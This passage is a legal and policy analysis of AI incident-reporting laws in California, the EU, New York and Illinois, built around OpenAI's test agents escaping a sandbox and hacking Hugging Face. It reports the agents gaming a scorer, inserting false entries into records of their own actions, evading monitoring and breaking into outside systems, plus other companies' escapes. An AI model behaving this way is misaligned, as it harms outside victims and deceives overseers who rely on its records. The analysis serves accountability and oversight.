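Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was far below a billion dollars, which rules out the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), who write for the legal research group LawAI, applied each element of that definition to the incident and concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law arguably did not require a report.

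The first question was whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They had bypassed their restrictions and, it seemed at the time, tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which may count as deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available without hiding anything, and in July nobody outside the company could tell which.

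METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provided much of the missing evidence a month later. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a Redwood researcher joined two of its staff for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the automated scorer that would grade their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer operated. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Agents had inserted false entries into about 7 per cent of the records, though all the false entries the investigators found were small.

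This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, though a company could still argue that its models had cheated in an exam and had not tried to escape supervision. In every case METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about tricking the scorer, not people. They wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. However, the statute refers to deceiving the developer, not a human employee, and the scorer and the records were OpenAI's. I expect a court would now find the deception element harder to dismiss than Arnold and Llerena did in July.

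The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit that deception. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported. The article said SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym measures hacking skill in a closed environment and was not designed to elicit tampered records or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, and it is probably the easiest of the three to meet.

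The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena pointed out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that an incident with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. Their reading was reasonable in July, but in August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were becoming capable enough that real loss of control could occur. Having published that, OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the incident showed no material increase in risk. The incident also involved, on a small scale, two of the dangers SB 53 names: an unsupervised cyberattack and models evading their developer's control.

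It remains uncertain whether such agents would do something far worse if it helped them pass a test. METR's report says it did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm in other circumstances.

So each element is arguable, and a company needs only a plausible doubt about one of them to justify not reporting. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a report depend on whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, when officials need the report to find that out.

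At the hearing on August 10, sixteen days before METR published its findings on concealment, Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later defended the outcome, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

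That is true but a weak defence here. An emergency office does not need a report of every stolen laptop, but a company whose own models attack an outsider without instructions has had a very different kind of incident from one that is hacked. A legislator could distinguish the two in one sentence.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Bauer-Kahan added that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

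### Who exposed what

The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, which detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. After the alert of July 19, OpenAI's investigators were able to compare their own records with the public account of the break-in, and they made the connection within a day. They might have found the attack in those records even without that account.

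Relying on victims to disclose incidents works only if they notice the incident and are willing to speak. Hugging Face was unusually good at both. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Hugging Face's technical account, published on July 29, contained code and evidence from its systems that OpenAI's later report lacked.

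Reporters revealed facts that neither company had volunteered. A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) cites a July 24 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for a week. OpenAI's timeline later confirmed this. On July 28, Reuters reported that the agents had also reached systems at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI then updated its post to confirm that the agents had broken into four accounts on four services, which it did not name, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face soon clarified that the agents had not breached Modal's own infrastructure. METR later explained that they had entered an environment rented by a Modal customer.

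Although no reporting law required it to, OpenAI published most of what the public now knows. It admitted that its monitoring had failed and that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A confidential one-paragraph report to Cal OES would have told the public far less. But OpenAI also chose when to publish each fact and what to leave out. Its staff revealed at a security conference on August 5 that the trouble had started in May, and the full report followed three weeks later.

 

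The legislators who questioned Snow on August 10 therefore did not yet have OpenAI's account of the June alert, or its admission that a team had seen warning signs in late May. Forlini noticed that the report does not include the prompt, the initial instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

### What the invited investigators agreed not to ask

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate and gave them what was, on paper, remarkable access. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. Legal discovery produces original records like these, but SB 53 does not. When the investigators complained that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more.

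OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the activity in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the days in which the company discovered what had happened. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because agents first gained administrator access to the shared service then, but checking that claim was also outside the scope of the investigation.

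The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions
- whether and how they worked together
- whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last one. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

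All seven agreed questions are about the models or the test, not the people at OpenAI. They do not cover the decision to let the run continue, for example, even though the June 27 alert fell within the agreed dates.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. Lawyers who sued tobacco companies did not depend on those companies' goodwill for future work.

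That is why nobody outside OpenAI can yet say what the company knew, and when. Nathan Calvin of Encode called this an open question and complained that the METR report hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. OpenAI has partly answered it. The company says the responders to the June alert knew that agents were using a message board, but that on July 5 the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. The harder question is why people stopped passing the information on at some point between June 27 and July 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others, a difference that matters a good deal in deciding who was at fault. The emails and chat messages from those eight days would probably settle the matter.

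### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July, KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. Some cases soon became public. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had got onto the internet and hacked another company because of a setup mistake in a test run by Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

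More OpenAI cases came out. Reuters tied the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on June 18, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. The portal held aggregate data, and the government said no personal information had been accessed.

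The Hugging Face incident does not seem to have been isolated. In May, before it happened, METR published a report on internal AI agents, using information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided voluntarily. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. Companies will evidently share such information with a group they trust, but they seem slower to publish it under their own names unless a competitor, a victim or a reporter has gone first.

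### Officials start asking their own questions

Once the incident was public, officials could seek more information than OpenAI chose to publish. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition's letter did not compel OpenAI to answer, but Alabama, a member of the coalition, issued a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama does not appear to have published any findings.

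California moved furthest: Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an accusation of deceptive safety claims. These are allegations, and the case has barely begun.

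The word "knowingly" is important because the state will need to prove what people at OpenAI understood in May, June and early July, which the invited investigators agreed not to examine. If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, discovery will let the state's lawyers request the messages around the June alert and question the on-call staff under oath. As in the federal tobacco case, the government did not have to wait for an injured plaintiff, and Bonta sued four months after the attack.

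The complaint's caption cites older laws, so SB 53 seems to have contributed little to this. A lawsuit also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. If OpenAI settles early, the documents could stay sealed unless the state insists on publishing them, as Minnesota did.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The commission has not needed a new AI law to do this, and it does not appear to have accused either company of a violation so far.

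Congress has achieved the least. Its members asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", Mission Local reported in September. A letter from individual members has no legal force, though a committee can issue a subpoena.

Officials made these demands long before any mass harm, but only after Hugging Face's announcement. An attorney general cannot send a subpoena about an incident they don't know about, so someone still has to disclose it first.

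### What California has changed and what it has only proposed

The obvious fix is to require companies to report an escape even if it harms no one. Arnold and Llerena propose this for stolen models and loss of control, and would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures. They want more attention to models that companies use only internally, since the most capable models will usually be used internally first. They would also give an agency the power to refine the rules and investigate. To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest a short notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem.

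A wider reporting duty might have alerted California before or during the Hugging Face attack. If the law had given OpenAI 15 days to report any unauthorised internet access by a model under test, a report would have been due by June 10, a month before the attack, counting from May 26. Counting from the June 27 alert, it would have been due by July 12, in the middle of the attack. Meeting either deadline would have required the employees who noticed the problem to recognise it as reportable and tell somebody with the authority to report it, and OpenAI's account gives little reason for confidence that they would have. Even with a report, Cal OES could not have ordered the company to stop testing. But a legal deadline might have led someone at OpenAI to investigate why agents were leaving each other messages.

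A wider duty would also cover many trivial incidents. OpenAI found, for example, that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, mostly to read public information. Arnold and Llerena's test, which asks whether an event would change the public's understanding of risk, does not solve this because the company would still have to judge whether an event qualified. A plain factual trigger, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission, would be cruder but harder to dispute.

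OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, although its leaders opposed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 leaves most small companies alone and fines only large developers, so there is less reason here than with AI regulation generally to suspect a rich company of favouring rules its smaller competitors cannot afford. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had already suffered the embarrassment of disclosure and would like its competitors to face the same obligation. Its support is worth having either way, though support for a specific bill that would burden the company would mean more.

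Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time and has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047's annual outside audits would at least have given someone other than OpenAI a reason to look at its test environments. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

So far, updates to California's rules have mostly left the reporting duty unchanged. SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessors, is law, but mandatory independent testing is still only a recommendation. Executive Order N-9-26 is also in force, but a governor's order can only direct state agencies, not change a statute. OpenAI's request and Arnold and Llerena's ideas are still proposals, and no amendment to the four categories appears to have passed. If another developer's agents broke into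 another company and nobody was hurt, its lawyers could still advise that the law doesn't require a report, as OpenAI's could have in July.

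## The EU AI Act: reports to a regulator that can demand documents

Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face incident fell below California's reporting threshold, but OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act requires more detailed reports than SB 53 does, and it lets the AI Office demand any information a company left out. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company never releases, like the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

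### What the most capable models' providers must do

The Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue test. The provider must:

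- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- protect the model against theft and attack
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, "without undue delay"

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear disasters, cyberattacks, models escaping human control, manipulation of people and violations of fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

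The duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models released from that date, and older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### A definition written for AI systems

To count as serious under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" must cause at least one of the following, even if only indirectly, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025):

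- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The criticism is fair, even though it comes from companies that would have to report and so have a reason to complain. For instance, it is hard to say when copying a database becomes serious harm to property.

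The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to providers of models. A system is the product built around a trained model, so ChatGPT is a system and GPT-5.6 is one of the models inside it. Read literally, the definition might not cover the theft of a model's weights, since no system has malfunctioned. A court would probably avoid such a literal reading, because the reporting duty in Article 55 would then apply to very little. The mismatch matters less for agents, because a model equipped with tools, like those that broke into Hugging Face, is arguably a system.

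A more serious limitation is that the list covers only harms that have already happened. If a model deceives its developer, or gets onto the internet without causing damage, the provider has no serious incident to report. SB 53 is a little better here because it covers at least some deception before anyone is hurt.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) addresses the definition, but for a different duty, Article 73, under which providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities. The draft counts "unexpected behaviors" as a possible incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, and that describes runaway agents well. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*,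 breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. A provider's lawyers could therefore cite the draft to argue either for or against reporting.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies much of what the Act leaves open. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, similar to the frontier AI framework under SB 53, and a model report explaining to the AI Office how they assessed the model's risks and what they did about them. California's nearest equivalent to the model report, the transparency report, is public, but a company can keep it short.

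The Code also covers near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training firm, points out that the Act never mentions them. Hennis found them in three of the Code's measures. A near miss can require a signatory to reassess its framework or update a model report, and signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks. Incident reports must also eventually describe any related patterns, including data on near misses. But none of these provisions requires a signatory to report a near miss by itself. When OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May 2026, the Code gave the company a reason to re-examine its own documents but did not require it to alert the EU regulator.

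For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
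| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The voluntary code includes cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the outcomes in the Act's definition. California's law has a large gap here, because stolen weights become reportable only after somebody is killed or injured. But a voluntary code cannot widen a statute, so a company could argue that a breach must still lead to one of the Act's listed harms before any deadline applies.

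The Commission has also published a reporting template. The initial report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It must say what the company has done about the incident and what the company recommends the authorities do. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

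This is far more than the short and plain statement California requires. An honest account of the chain of events behind the Hugging Face attack would have to include the June 27 alert and the advice to let the test continue. But the company writes the account itself, to the best of its knowledge, and may consult the people who gave that advice.

Both the Code and the Commission state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal compares this to the EU's data protection rules, under which notifying a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold. The assurance is fairly narrow, because the AI Office may still use the facts in a report to open a case. Its reporting system therefore has to serve both learning and accountability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose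 AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and observed that reporting systems rarely serve both, partly because the prospect of a fine can deter reports.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign. Meta's refusal matters more now that one of its models has hacked another company during a test.

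Article 55 still applies to a company that does not sign the Code. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects such companies to comply with the substance of the Code's chapters in another way. But the fixed deadlines, the four-weekly updates and the near-miss provisions are in the Code, not in Article 55. A company that had not signed could wait three weeks to report an incident and say there had been no undue delay, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise.

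### Powers to ask questions

The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties during their first year. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to use four main powers:

- requesting information and documents (Article 91)
- obtaining access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92)
- requiring a provider to correct a failure or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)
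- fining a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101)

A company also risks a fine if it ignores a request, answers inaccurately or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

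These powers let the Commission choose its questions and obtain original documents, as an adversary can in discovery. SB 53 lacks both features. Article 91 covers any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance, which could include the raw test results behind a model report or the messages in which staff discussed whether to stop a test. The Commission does not have to wait for an injured plaintiff or a false statement.

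Access to the model is something the tobacco plaintiffs didn't need, because they could buy a cigarette in any shop and analyse it. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer lets them.

The powers are weaker than discovery in other ways. None of them lets officials question an engineer under oath. The AI Office will also have trouble knowing which internal messages to ask for, as Minnesota's lawyers did before they obtained the tobacco companies' indexes. A company that omits an embarrassing document can be fined only if somebody finds out that the document exists.

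Insiders could alert the AI Office through the confidential whistleblower tool it has opened for people who work with providers. The office has also opened complaint channels for others, and it can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford.

That may not be enough expertise. In November 2026 three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their complaint is fair, since a regulator that receives a thousand pages of evaluation data needs people who can tell whether the tests were any good.

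The public will probably see little of what the AI Office obtains, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential information and does not require them to publish incident reports. The Act has no equivalent of the settlement terms that made the tobacco companies' files public.

### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents. Both claims are probably right, though neither is obvious from the Act's text.

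The first difficulty is establishing that the incident caused a harm the law covers. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure failed. Breaking into a company's servers might be serious harm to property if that term covers compromised computers and the cost of cleaning them up. It might also breach data protection law if the agents reached personal data, though a handful of accounts would fall well short of the large-scale interference described in the draft guidance for high-risk systems.

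The case for reporting is much stronger under the Code, which OpenAI had signed and which expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI had discovered by July 20 that its own agents were responsible. Counting from that date, a first report was due by about July 25.

It is harder to show that the Act covered the models at all. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, traces the problem to three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that an unreleased model has no provider, so nobody has to report what it does.

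However, as Arnold and Llerena noted, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was its provider, and the incident only had to lead to harm "directly or indirectly". OpenAI might reply that it was testing Sol in a laboratory with the usual safeguards switched off, but the research exclusion covers work done before a model reaches the market, so it fits poorly if the model was already on sale.

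That argument is available only because OpenAI happened to be testing a commercial model alongside the unreleased one. If the next attack involves only research models, the company may have no duty to report it, even if the attack is worse.

Some lawyers think the Act reaches further. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble offers some support. It lifts the duties when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might not qualify. A model used only for a hacking test probably would, unless it affected someone's rights by breaking into their account.

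The Code's incident duties also apply throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal. They therefore cover an escape during testing if the company later sells the model, but not an escape by a research model that the company never plans to release. An outsider cannot tell in July which models will be on sale by October.

The Act's research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which means planned trials outside the laboratory. The agents' attack on a real company does not clearly make OpenAI's test such a trial, because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside a closed environment.

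A court could therefore decide either way about a pure research model, and until one does, a company's lawyers have a respectable argument for not reporting. California's law has almost the opposite weakness, as a comparison on the facts of July shows:

| Question | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover an unreleased model? | Yes, if its training used enough computing power | Disputed |
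| Is a break-in reportable if nobody is hurt? | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, at least for companies that signed the Code |
| When is the first report due? | Within 15 days | Within 5 days for companies that signed the Code |
| What happened in this case? | Cal OES said the incident did not meet the threshold | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office |
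| Can the office demand more information? | Not under SB 53 | Yes, and it can fine a company for failing to answer |

OpenAI's report does not show what the Act required. The company itself made the attack public, so it had little to lose by also telling a regulator.

### The incidents OpenAI did not report

OpenAI's treatment of two other incidents better shows how it interprets the duty. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

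A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported its agents' takeover of a German website, which they used as a message board.

Hennis writes that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the German site, a dormant wiki. Euractiv's account differs, and it is safer to rely on because it is later and distinguishes the wiki from the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI did report.

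Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That reading may also be correct. Hennis points out that nobody died because of the wiki, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents filling an abandoned site with chatter falls far short of serious harm to property.

This is a good reason to change the definition. Both incidents happened in the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face, and both involved agents using outside websites in ways nobody had intended. If OpenAI had noticed either one at the time and reported it, the AI Office would have had weeks of warning. The office could have asked the company questions, though it did not yet have the power to require answers.

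OpenAI itself might also have been able to find the wiki. The Code lists public forums among the places a signatory may monitor for signs of problems with its models. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Huxiu's commentary, more than 30 recipients got them, though the Commission has not published the list. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that recipients with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

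Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the questions about security included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by October 9 the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from both companies. This is the clearest practical difference from SB 53, which gives Cal OES no such power.

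In November, according to Uuk, the Commission was pressing both companies to say how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KQED had raised a similar question about the number of incidents in July, when nobody outside the companies could find out the answer. The companies now risk a fine if they give the Commission a false number, but the public may never see what they report.

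Bloomberg has reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. It does not appear to have fined either company or ordered any change to a model.

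Any formal case will have to deal with the research exemption. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could get around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then rest on the duty to assess and reduce risk, and OpenAI's incident report would be no defence. This argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming it was on sale in the EU, because OpenAI would have had to assess the model's risks anyway. For the research model, the Commission would still have to show that the Act applied.

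*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its existing rules give regulators the tools they need, while legal experts question how far those powers extend. If the Commission loses the dispute over the exemption, only an amendment to the Act could require a company to report the next escape by a model it never meant to release.

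## New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the challenges to state laws

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 probably would not. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature rewrote the act on California's model, which Illinois then followed in SB 315. Both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, though each added something that California's law lacks.

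### What New York's bill lost

The New York State Senate's original bill of March 2025, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was in some ways closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required an annual outside audit, protected whistleblowers and set fines as a share of what a company had spent on computing to train its frontier models. It also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to escape liability.

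The legislature passed a version without those provisions. It still banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. It also required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments repealed the earlier text and replaced it with a new one, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so articles written before that date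 often give thresholds, deadlines and fines that no longer apply.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
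| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of computing costs | $30 million | $3 million |

Hochul had a point about specificity, since nobody had defined an unreasonable risk. But that doesn't explain the lower fines or the removal of the rule on test records, which was one of the bill's more specific provisions. Investigators want the original results after an accident, and New York no longer requires companies to keep them.

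The final law also dropped an explicit ban on knowingly misleading omissions. It kept only a ban on false or misleading statements, the same rule California has.

### What New York's law gained

The new law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and makes the large developers pay for it. DFS is better suited to this work than an emergency services office because it already supervises companies and receives their reports of cyberattacks.

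A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and three people who will answer official inquiries, so it discloses little about safety. But the act says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DFS might be able to ask for more. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

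New York's law also makes smaller gains over California's. Its frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles the same ten topics as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' frameworks as identical, which is nearly right, but the words "in detail" give the Attorney General an argument against a vague framework. A company that wants to send summaries of its internal risk assessments less often than every three months needs the office's agreement in New York, while in California it only has to tell Cal OES.

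New York Attorney General Letitia James created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). She would bring any suit for breaking the RAISE Act's main duties.

### What starts the 72 hours

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. New York gives it 72 hours, and the final text names two events that start the clock:

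- a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred
- the developer's learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred

The act joins these two triggers with "or" and doesn't specify which applies if a company learns the facts three weeks before it makes its determination. A company's lawyers would prefer the later date, and they could point out that Hochul's memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a determination. The better reading is that the earlier event counts. Otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its determination, and the second trigger would have no effect.

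The difference would have mattered at OpenAI, where on-call staff knew about the agents' message board before the leaders of incident response understood it. Such confusion gives a company more time to report if the deadline runs from its determination that an incident occurred, but may not if the deadline runs from when it knew the facts, because courts usually treat what employees learn on the job as known to the company.

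Illinois avoids the problem by using only the second trigger.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

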